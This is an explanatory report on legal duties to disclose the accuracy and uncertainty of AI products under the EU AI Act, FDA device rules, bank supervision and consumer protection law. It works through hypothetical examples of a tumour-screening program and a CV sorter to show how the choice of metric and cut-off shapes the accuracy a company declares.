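# Legal duties to disclose how accurate and how uncertain AI is, and whether they can be met

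## What accuracy and uncertainty mean, and four kinds of legal duty

Several bodies of law require companies that sell or use artificial intelligence (AI) to disclose how often it errs or how far people can rely on its output. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require the makers of certain risky products to state an accuracy level in the instructions. Medical device regulators look at how a diagnostic product performs for the medical use its maker names. Bank supervisors expect banks to test the statistical models behind decisions such as lending. Consumer protection agencies act against sellers who advertise accuracy they cannot show. Italy's agency has also begun to press chatbot companies to warn users that answers may be false.

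A company can most easily meet duties to disclose accuracy and uncertainty for a product with one job, such as a program that checks chest scans for tumours. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do many jobs, such as drafting contracts, translating poems and explaining blood tests. Whether anyone can give an honest figure for its accuracy depends partly on the state of testing and partly on what the terms mean, because "accuracy" and "uncertainty" each cover several things that people measure in different ways.

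### Accuracy on a set of cases

Suppose 50 of 1,000 chest scans show a tumour, and a program outputs "no tumour" for every scan. It is right about the 950 scans without a tumour, so its accuracy, in the everyday sense of the share of answers that are right, is 95%, even though it finds no tumours.

A second program flags 40 of the 50 tumours, and raises a false alarm on 95 of the 950 healthy scans. That makes 40 + 855 = 895 right answers and an accuracy of 89.5%, lower than the useless program's. Two other figures bring out the difference. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches: 40 out of 50, or 80%, against zero for the first program. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears: 855 out of 950, or 90%, against 100%. Accuracy is an average of the two, weighted by how common the condition is:

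accuracy = 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 90% = 89.5%

With a tumour in only one scan out of twenty, sensitivity hardly counts towards the total.

Each of these figures is a metric, meaning a rule for turning test results into a number. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, list 22 metrics calculated from the same four counts (tumours caught, tumours missed, false alarms and correct all-clears). One of them, balanced accuracy, is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The useless program scores 50% on it and the second scores 85%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for a task closer to current AI, choosing a language model to grade other models' outputs. Unsafe outputs are often rare in safety tests, so a grader that approves everything can get a high plain accuracy.

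Someone whose scan has just come up positive wants to know how many of the alarms are true, a share that statisticians call precision or positive predictive value. The second program raised 135 alarms and 40 were right, which is 30%. That share depends heavily on how rare tumours are. Here is the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on different mixes of scans:

| Scans with a tumour, per 1,000 | Accuracy of the "always no" program | Accuracy of the second program | Share of the second program's alarms that are true |
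|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 85% | 89% |
| 50 | 95% | 89.5% | 30% |
| 5 | 99.5% | about 90% | 4% |
| 1 | 99.9% | about 90% | 0.8% |

The program's accuracy creeps upward as its alarms become nearly worthless.

Real tests behave the same way. Germany's public health institute calculated this for a rapid COVID test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If 10% of the people tested were infected, 81.6% of positive results would be right, but if 5 in 10,000 were infected, only 2.0% would be. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Participants had to use the disease's prevalence and the test's sensitivity and specificity to work out the chance that a patient with a positive result was ill. Depending on the problem, between 65%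 and 93% of them got it wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. The sample is small, and the problems used percentages, which people find harder than plain counts such as "40 of 135", but clinical information materials usually use percentages too. A maker can therefore publish the correct sensitivity and specificity and still leave most readers with a false idea of what a positive result means.

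AI products have this problem too. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* examined three detectors of AI-generated images on western blots, the pictures of protein bands common in biology journals. If one blot in 200 is fake, only about 1% of the blots flagged by the best detector are fake, so an editor who acted on every flag would accuse about 95 honest authors for each forger.

The seller can also influence these numbers. Many programs output a score, and a person picks the cut-off above which the score counts as an alarm. In one scenario that Baygin and colleagues constructed, the same scores for the same 2,000 cases gave a sensitivity of 95% with 35% of alarms true at one cut-off, and a sensitivity of 78% with 70% of alarms true at another. A company that may choose both its metric and its cut-off has considerable freedom to make a product look better than it is.

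So a figure needs a metric and a set of cases, and for a legal duty somebody has to decide which cases count. EU law does this through the product's intended purpose, which Article 3 of the AI Act defines as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. (The provider is whoever develops the product, or has it developed, and puts it on the market.) The instructions, technical documents and sales materials all fix that use, so a carelessly worded brochure can widen it. A tumour program for screening healthy adults and the same program for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having cancer have different intended purposes, and they are in different rows of the table above.

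In the Act, "accuracy" has a looser meaning than the share of right answers. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) and *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) both interpret it as something close to performance, which the Act defines as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. On that reading, the share of right answers is one of many possible metrics, and it would be a poor one for the tumour program.

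### Doubt about a figure and doubt about an answer

People use "uncertainty" for two different things, and the methods for dealing with them have little in common.

One kind of uncertainty is doubt about a measured figure. The second program caught 40 of 50 tumours, but on another 50 it might catch 36, or 43. By a standard formula, the result is consistent with a true sensitivity of about 67% to 89%, a range that statisticians call a confidence interval. The range for specificity is much narrower, about 88% to 92%, because it is based on 950 healthy scans. Although the test used 1,000 scans, only the 50 with tumours measure sensitivity, the figure that matters most to a patient with a tumour. More scans would narrow the range for sensitivity only if they included more tumours.

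Evaluators of language models must also decide what an accuracy figure refers to. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes in its report AI 800-3 between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark is supposed to represent. Estimates of accuracy on the wider population are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it.

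Uncertainty can also mean doubt about a single answer. A hospital could test a program on ten million scans, measure its sensitivity very precisely, and still not know whether a particular alarm is correct. Some programs attach a probability to each output, such as "tumour, 70%". To check those probabilities, a tester gathers all the cases that got 70% and counts how many were tumours. If about 70% were, and the same holds at other levels, the program is calibrated.

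Accuracy testing cannot replace that check. Baygin and colleagues made three versions of one predictor that gave identical yes-or-no decisions on 5,000 cases, so all three had the same accuracy, 76.9%. One version's probabilities matched the outcomes, another's were too extreme, and the third's were too close to 50%. A user could not have seen these differences from the accuracy figure alone, though they would have mattered to anyone relying on the probabilities.

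A law can require information about either kind of doubt. It can require a company to state a product's measured accuracy, and an honest statement would include how uncertain that figure is. It can also require the company to help users judge when to distrust a particular answer. A company could fully meet the first duty without doing anything to meet the second.

### Models and systems

The maker of a tumour program can work out which cases to test from the program's intended purpose. Many AI products now contain a component, such as a large language model, that has no such purpose of its own. The AI Act calls this component a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products.

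A system is the finished product. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, models are components that become systems only when other parts, such as a user interface, are added. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents and found that the two are poorly distinguished. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" or a related term but only 43 for models, many of which define a model only by its relation to a system. For AI that runs on neural networks, they propose defining the model as the trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). They would define the system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

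The boundary between a model and the application built on it determines who is legally responsible for what. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model because the parts they had added had led the model to produce that material.

The distinction between a model and a system matters for accuracy too. Suppose a start-up takes a language model from a large AI company, adds instructions, a store of drug leaflets and a chat window, and sells the result to hospitals as a tool that answers questions about medication. A legal publisher puts the same model into a search tool for court rulings. The two systems will have different error rates because the questions, documents and instructions differ. Under the Act, the start-up is the provider of its system, and a hospital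 that uses the tool professionally is a deployer. The start-up can collect a few thousand medication questions and count the mistakes. The AI company can run benchmarks, but it has no basis for choosing one set of questions that would give the accuracy of the model itself.

Some finished products do not narrow the model down in this way. Article 3 also recognises general-purpose AI systems, such as a chatbot for the general public, which contain a general-purpose model and can still serve a variety of purposes. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence, raise the same difficulty when their makers sell them for no particular task. The European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, since it usually has some form of interface. Such a product has a provider, an interface and users, so it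 seems to suit a law on products, but its intended purpose is too broad to determine a set of test cases.

### Four kinds of duty

The legal duties differ in who receives the information and in how much a company has to measure first. They come in four kinds.

The first kind of duty is to declare an accuracy figure to users. Article 15 of the AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system, one in a category subject to the Act's strictest product requirements, to state the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used. The EU has postponed this requirement, and *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the new dates as December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and August 2028 for the other. Once the duty applies, a provider cannot avoid it by saying nothing, so it is the most demanding of the four for anyone who does not know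 how to measure accuracy.

In banking, a company accounts for error to a supervisor, and the public sees nothing. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US agencies, describes how a bank should validate its models, which means checking with evidence that they perform as expected for their use. One method is to compare a model's outputs with what later happened. This is a duty only in a loose sense, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards. It also excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) and AI agents. It uses "model" in an older and wider sense, for any complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates using statistical, economic or financial theory.

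A third kind of duty, which lawyers call substantiation, applies only when a seller chooses to make a claim, and requires the seller to have evidence for it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the agency's complaint, independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose content, and the company had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic writing. Both figures could be right for the texts they were measured on. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

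The last kind is a duty to warn that output may be wrong. On 30 April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority closed investigations into the chatbot companies DeepSeek and Mistral and the company behind NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. The investigations concerned hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The authority accepted commitments from the companies instead of finding an infringement. The companies now show a permanent notice in Italian below the chat window, and they tell customers before purchase or registration to verify what the chatbot produces. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, though the authority acknowledged that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. A company can put up such a notice without testing its chatbot, since every chatbot on the market sometimes gets things wrong.

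## The declared level of accuracy under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's accuracy duty applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, or if it is a regulated product (or a safety component of one) that an outside body must assess before sale, such as an MRI scanner. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives software that sorts CVs for recruiters as an example of a high-risk use. Such software is a useful example for tracing the duty through the Act because a mistake can lose somebody a job interview and because a small company can easily build it on a general-purpose model. Suppose that a start-up sells a CV sorter, a program that reads each job application and marks it "interview" or "reject".

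### What the provider must test and declare

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The provider must state the levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. The Act gives no minimum figure or formula. EU product legislation generally sets the result a manufacturer must achieve, and technical standards describe ways of achieving it. It was still unclear whether anyone was developing the benchmarks when *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* appeared in 2026.

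Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers the instructions themselves. The provider has to give the level of accuracy against which the system has been "tested and validated and which can be expected", which includes both a past result and a prediction. The start-up may have tested its sorter on old applications from three client firms, while a hospital that buys it wants to know how well it will sort nurses' applications next spring. The provider must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected accuracy, so the start-up would have to disclose if the sorter does worse on scanned documents or foreign diplomas.

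Other items in Article 13 are conditional. The instructions must include performance for particular groups of people and information about the test data only "when appropriate", and must help the deployer interpret the output only "where applicable". These instructions are for the deployer, here the hospital. Article 13 gives the applicants no right to see the figure.

Article 9, on risk management, governs the testing behind the declared accuracy figure. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" (limits such as a maximum share of errors) that it has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Suppose the start-up decides that the sorter must pick out at least 85% of suitable applicants, and the test gives 60%. The sorter has failed, and because the threshold was set in advance, the start-up should not be able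 to justify the launch by pointing out that 88% of all the sorter's decisions were right. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, though, because the start-up sets the threshold itself and will probably have seen plenty of trial results before doing so.

Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. The documentation must describe the metrics and the test data, and include test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people, so an inspector has some means of checking what the provider knew and when. The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the particular system, and record the accuracy it expects overall and for the specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used. Article 13 requires the group figures only "when appropriate", but Annex IV has no such qualifier, so the start-up's file could contain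 a figure for older applicants that its customers never see.

An authority may not see it for a long time either. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* points out that providers can assess their own compliance in most cases. The 2026 amendments also allow smaller companies to keep simpler documentation.

After sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as customers use it, and Annex IV requires a plan for doing so. Deployers have to monitor the system too. This is difficult for a CV sorter, because an employer finds out whether the people it interviewed were suitable but learns nothing about the people the program rejected. If the sorter began turning away more good applicants, the customer's records would not show it. To detect the change, the start-up would have to persuade some customers to interview a random selection of rejected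 applicants, and customers buy a CV sorter to avoid such extra interviews.

### Whether the figure needs a margin of error

None of these provisions mentions a confidence interval, a margin of error or any other measure of uncertainty. On a literal reading, the start-up may print "sensitivity: 60%" without saying how uncertain that figure is. Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, refers to a stricter model, EU law on weighing and measuring instruments, which sets maximum permissible errors. A petrol pump, for example, may misstate the volume by no more than half a percent. The AI Act has no equivalent limit, and it would be hard to write one because "suitable applicant", unlike "litre", has no fixed meaning.

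The words "can be expected" support a more demanding reading. Suppose the start-up's test included 200 suitable applicants and the sorter picked out 120 of them. The measured sensitivity is 60%, but by the same standard formula as for the tumour program, the result is consistent with a true value of about 53% to 67%. NIST's distinction applies here too, because the 60% describes the test result, while the sensitivity the hospital can expect on future applications has to be estimated. Article 13 also requires the instructions to be complete and correct, and Recital 74 urges providers to avoid misleading statements. A company that knew the range but printed only its midpoint would have some trouble showing that its instructions were complete. The more demanding reading therefore seems better, at least where the test was small enough for the range to matter to a buyer. But a recital is not binding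 by itself, and there is no case law on the accuracy requirement.

A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) falls somewhere in between. It includes "error margins" among the things a provider must document under point 3 of Annex IV, although the phrase does not appear there. Elsewhere it puts confidence intervals in a "model card", a summary sheet it recommends to providers who want to do more than the law requires. If the margin belongs only in the technical file, the hospital would see only the 60% figure, while an inspector would see the range of 53% to 67%.

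The Act is vaguer about the uncertainty of a single output than about a system's overall accuracy. AESIA recommends that output should "ideally" come with a measure of uncertainty, and gives the example of a program for choosing which employees to promote, which sets a confidence value from the combined responses of several models. The Act itself does not require such a value, but it does require, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output. If the CV sorter displays "82% match", the start-up should arguably explain what the 82 means and whether such scores are calibrated. If it displays only "interview" or "reject", nothing in Article 13 clearly obliges the start-up to add a score.

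Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits and interpret their output correctly. Someone could argue that proper oversight is impossible if a system outputs only "reject". But that argument would not easily establish a duty to compute a probability for every answer, which can take a lot of computation with a large language model. Currently, a provider that shows no confidence value has less to explain than one that shows a poor one, so the transparency rules oddly give providers a reason to leave it out.

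### Four choices that the Act leaves to the provider

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* identifies four decisions that the Act leaves largely open and that affect any declared accuracy. The provider has to choose a metric, decide how to balance several metrics against each other, choose data that represent the real use, and set a threshold for what is good enough. The paper's example is a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The same decisions affect the accuracy declared for the CV sorter, which has the added difficulty that "suitable" is a matter of opinion, whereas a laboratory can confirm a melanoma.

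Suppose experienced recruiters have judged 200 of 1,000 past applications to be suitable. The program gives every application a score, and the start-up tries a strict and a lenient cut-off for inviting applicants to interview.

| | Strict cut-off | Lenient cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants marked "interview" (of 200) | 120 | 180 |
| Unsuitable applicants marked "interview" (of 800) | 40 | 160 |
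| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are right) | 88% | 82% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
| Precision (share of "interview" marks that are right) | 75% | 53% |
| F1 score | 67% | 67% |
| F2 score | 62.5% | 79% |

With the strict cut-off, the start-up could truthfully declare 88%, 60%, 95% or 75%, depending on the metric. The 88% accuracy figure sounds best to most buyers, but it is the least informative, because a program that rejected everybody would be 80% accurate. Annex IV requires the provider to justify its choice of metric, but neither the Act nor any existing standard prescribes a metric for a given use or a form for the justification.

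AESIA's guide shows how wide the choice of metric is. For a program that detects false police reports, it selects the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. That figure does not depend on a cut-off, so for the CV sorter it would be the same in both columns of the table, although the strict version turns away 80 suitable people and the lenient one 20. AESIA also has the provider add the full counts of right and wrong decisions, which solves this problem. The guide also accepts perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as an accuracy metric for the same program, but a police officer could not learn from it how often the program marks an honest complaint as false.

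**The balance.** Providers often merge precision and sensitivity into one number, the F score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity ÷ (β² × precision + sensitivity)

The provider chooses β. A value of 1 weights precision and sensitivity equally, and a value of 2 gives sensitivity more weight. The two versions of the sorter have the same F1 score, but the lenient one has a much higher F2 score and the strict one has higher plain accuracy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* points out that the effect of β is not linear, so an outsider who sees only the score will struggle to work out how the provider weighed precision against sensitivity. Publishing the two metrics separately is more transparent, but the provider must still decide on a minimum for each.

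In hiring, a wrong rejection harms the applicant, while a wasted interview costs the employer, who is also the AI provider's customer.

Suppose 40 of the 200 suitable applicants trained abroad. With the strict cut-off, the program picks out 12 of them (30%) and 108 of the other 160 (67.5%), which gives the overall sensitivity of 60% in the table. If a hospital group buys the program and half of its suitable applicants trained abroad, it should expect a sensitivity of about 49%, even though the program is unchanged.

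A provider can guard against this with stratified sampling, which gives each group its proper share of the test data. Sampling this way gets harder with each added characteristic. Balancing a test set by sex, age, ethnicity and outcome at once requires either a very large collection of cases or a compromise. A compromise usually gets the share of each characteristic right but not the shares of combinations, such as older women who trained abroad. The group figures are also based on few people. With 12 out of 40, the true sensitivity for applicants who trained abroad could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%.

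The start-up must set a threshold for what result is good enough for sale. This threshold also changes the declared accuracy, because it determines which version customers get. If the company requires a sensitivity of at least 85%, it has to sell the lenient version and declare an accuracy of 82%. If it requires that at least 70% of the applicants marked "interview" be suitable, it has to sell the strict version and can declare 88%.

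A provider that judges the program against people has to choose between the average recruiter and the best one. The accuracy needed also depends on the program's role. In the melanoma example, a program that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should be more accurate than the dermatologists, while lower accuracy could be enough for one that supplements visits to a general practitioner. The provider must also decide how to account for chance. The lenient sorter's measured sensitivity is 90%, with a range of about 85% to 93%, so it meets a threshold of 88% if the provider uses the measured figure but not if the provider uses the lower end of the range.

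Companies therefore have wide latitude in what they declare. Two companies could sell the same program with the same strict cut-off, test it honestly, and declare different figures. One could report 88% accuracy on a mixed set of applications, and the other 49% sensitivity for a hospital group. Both would satisfy Article 15(3) as long as they named their metrics. A buyer comparing the two leaflets would choose the one declaring 88%, even though the programs are the same.

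### What makers of general-purpose models owe

The language model inside the CV sorter falls under a different chapter of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, summarises the duties. Article 53 requires the model's provider to document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and to give this documentation to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models) or national authorities on request. The provider must also give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act does not require it to publish the other documents.

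The information for companies that build on the model is the part that could help with accuracy. It is meant to give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and to let them meet their own obligations. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, compares this documentation to a model card that reports performance on benchmarks, and expects it to feed into the paperwork for the finished system. The legal minimum in Annex XII covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, supported formats, size, licence, and the data used to train and test it, but not test results. A start-up could argue that nobody can have a good understanding of a model's limits without some results, but it would have to rely on the general purpose of the rule rather than the list. Providers of free and open-source models with public parameters, architecture and usage information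 are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Under Article 55, providers of such models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. The evaluations cover dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons, or loss of human control over the model. A high score on such a test can mean the model is dangerous, and it doesn't measure how often the model misreads a nurse's CV.

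Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with nearly 1,000 participants, to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office may consider a company's adherence to the Code when it monitors compliance or sets a fine, but adherence does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

The Code does not fill the gap on accuracy, and could hardly do so. The Commission explains that the Act's requirements for systems depend on the context of use, while those for general-purpose models apply however the model is used. The Act therefore leads to evaluation results for the AI Office, technical information for builders and safety tests for the most capable models, but none of these is a public figure for how accurate a model is at a particular job.

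### Who declares when one company builds on another's model

The start-up is the provider of the finished system, so it must comply with the requirements for systems whether or not it also counts as the provider of a model. Teichmann calls such companies integrators and lists their duties, including documenting how the whole system performs. The company behind the model must cooperate, for example by supplying information. If that company sells a CV sorter of its own, it has both sets of duties.

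If the start-up trains the model further on old job applications (fine-tuning), it may also become the provider of a new model, with documentation duties limited to what it changed. Teichmann describes the point at which that happens as one of the Act's most significant grey areas. Under Article 25, someone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the provider's duties. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to screen its applicants could therefore be responsible for testing the chatbot at that task and declaring its accuracy, probably without realising it.

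The division of labour is workable for the start-up at the time of the test, because it can test the finished sorter itself. But if the model company later replaces the model with a newer version, the declared 60% no longer describes the product, which may now be better overall but worse on foreign diplomas. A careful start-up would want a contract that guarantees it a fixed version, or at least enough notice to repeat the test.

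### Dates, enforcement powers and missing standards

None of this binds the makers of high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products under EU safety law. The regulation also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection, as it might for medical devices. Under Article 111, the duties generally apply to systems already on the market by these dates only once their design changes significantly, so a CV sorter launched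 in November 2027 could stay on sale for some time without a declared accuracy.

Once the duties apply, national market surveillance authorities will be able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of similar size.

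So far the Commission has used its milder powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it has sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies changed afterwards. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the Commission to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines if necessary. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check providers' evaluation results, because the most demanding obligations now depend on what providers declare about themselves. The accuracy declaration for high-risk systems will have the same weakness.

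The postponement was mainly due to a lack of standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, traces the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one, which was August 2025 according to the Parliament and August 2026 according to a presentation by the Council of the EU. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

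Accuracy is one of the parts that are running late. When *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* was written, accuracy and robustness were to share a standard, Part 2 of a "trustworthiness framework". Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), which Luxembourg's authorities issued in July, lists Part 2 as transparency and has no part on accuracy. Accuracy has since become Part 4, and that project started on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. By then CEN and CENELEC had sent out the drafts on logging and risk management for comment.

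In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure that may speed up the accuracy standard by letting an AI standard skip the final formal vote if the comment round goes well. The quality management standard was published somewhat less than a year after its comment round began in late 2025. At that pace, the comment round on the accuracy standard would have to begin by about the start of 2027 for the standard to be ready when the duty starts for CV sorters.

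Following a standard is voluntary, but without one the start-up would have to defend its methods from scratch. A finished standard would help the start-up choose a metric, measure it and decide what to document. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy draft as general guidance that is not specific to any sector. Separate drafts on evaluating computer vision and language processing will be closer to actual products. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* predicts that even task-specific standards will not decide which errors matter most or how many are acceptable, because European standards bodies tend to avoid hard value judgements and there is no scientific consensus on such limits. The start-up, then a market surveillance authority and eventually a court would still have to judge whether 60% of suitable applicants is an "appropriate" share to let through.

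## Performance for a stated medical use

The maker of a diagnostic product can compare its results with something close to the truth, because a specialist with good equipment can usually establish whether a patient has a particular disease. An employer, by contrast, rarely finds out whether a rejected applicant would have been suitable. Since 1973 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required makers of laboratory tests to describe their performance on the label, with figures such as accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity where appropriate. Makers must relate those figures to a generally accepted method, using samples from normal and abnormal populations, and summarise the data behind them.

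The labelling rules for other devices are looser. A prescription device must come with information on its uses and hazards, but no general rule requires an accuracy figure. The FDA makes more exact demands when it reviews each product. The review starts from the product's intended use, the American counterpart of the AI Act's intended purpose. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For a new type of device, the FDA can set conditions that later products of that type must also meet.

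### A trial of one claim

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, shows how exact a declared accuracy can be. It tests for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. The device photographs both eyes in an ordinary doctor's office and gives a result without an eye specialist. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA authorised it in April 2018 as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. It is intended to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

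Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 such people at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with standard training took the device's photographs. Certified photographers then took wider stereoscopic pictures and a cross-sectional scan of each retina, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them on an established severity scale. That grading was the reference standard, the best available answer against which to count the device's errors. The researchers had defined "more than mild" as a particular grade on the scale, or swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye.

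The trial's targets were set in advance at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The device achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), and it obtained usable images from 96.1% of participants. The measured sensitivity was above the target, but with only 198 diseased participants the trial does not rule out a true sensitivity of 83%, which would miss the target.

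Even this trial produced two sets of figures. The FDA announced that the device correctly identified 87.4% of people with the disease (173 of 198) and 89.5% of those without it (556 of 621). The published paper adjusts its figures because the researchers deliberately recruited extra people likely to be ill. The two sets hardly differ, and a reader can trace the difference to a stated method.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common the disease is. The device raised 238 alarms in the trial, and 173 of them (73%) were correct. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, only about 48% of alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. That is tolerable for a device that refers people to an eye specialist, but would be much less so for one that started treatment.

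The FDA turned parts of this approach into a regulation for retinal diagnostic software. Companies must measure sensitivity, specificity, and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, with a confidence interval for each. They must also measure how results vary with the operator and the camera. The AI Act has no comparable rule on confidence intervals.

An individual patient, however, gets a result with no probability attached. *Position: Ophthalmology as a Lens for Trustworthy GenAI in Europe* argues that eye-care AI should give calibrated confidence estimates and detect images unlike those it was trained on, and that these features would help manufacturers meet European transparency and reliability rules.

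### What the FDA recommends and what companies publish

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI devices generally. It is a draft marked "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would only make recommendations. It reserves "validation" for evidence about a specific intended use, and warns companies not to use the word, as AI developers often do, for tuning a model during training. A company that confuses the two meanings could present results on data used to develop the model as if they came from an independent test.

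The draft recommends that companies plan their validation studies in advance, report performance with confidence intervals, and check how it varies with factors such as age, sex and ethnicity, and across clinical settings. It says labels should describe performance and known limits, and it includes an example model card for this. If customers can change the threshold at which the device raises an alarm, the company should describe the available settings, the performance range of each and how it chose them.

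A label can become outdated even if no one changes the settings. The draft describes data drift, in which changes in the equipment or systems that supply a device's data affect its performance without users noticing. It also encourages companies to use a predetermined change control plan, under which the FDA approves certain future modifications in advance. A company that follows the plan can then update the model without a new submission.

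The public record of these tests contains much less than the recommendations call for. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the FDA's public summaries of 1,012 devices on how much they disclosed about the model and its testing. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the devices had no reported clinical study, and more than half had no reported performance metric. Scores had risen by only 0.88 points since the FDA and its foreign counterparts published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021.

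*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%). The documents for another 218 stated that the company had done none. Only 41 of the studies were prospective, meaning that researchers recruited patients and then tested the device, as they did for IDx-DR. Results were available by sex for 145 devices and by age for 117. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023 and found that 660 gave no demographic information about patients.

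These counts probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. A summary may omit a study that the FDA has seen or that appears in the customer's instructions, and sensitivity is meaningless for software that sharpens an MRI image. But an outsider comparing two products before buying usually has only the summary. Medical Device Network reports that the FDA has also noted a weakness in the underlying evidence, because companies test many AI devices mainly on stored cases or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions.

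### Two sets of European instructions

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires instructions for use to state the device's intended purpose, patients and users, and its performance characteristics. For devices with a diagnostic or measuring function, the manufacturer must also indicate the limits of accuracy. This requirement is closer to a margin of error than anything in the AI Act's rules on instructions, but the Medical Device Regulation does not say how to calculate the limits.

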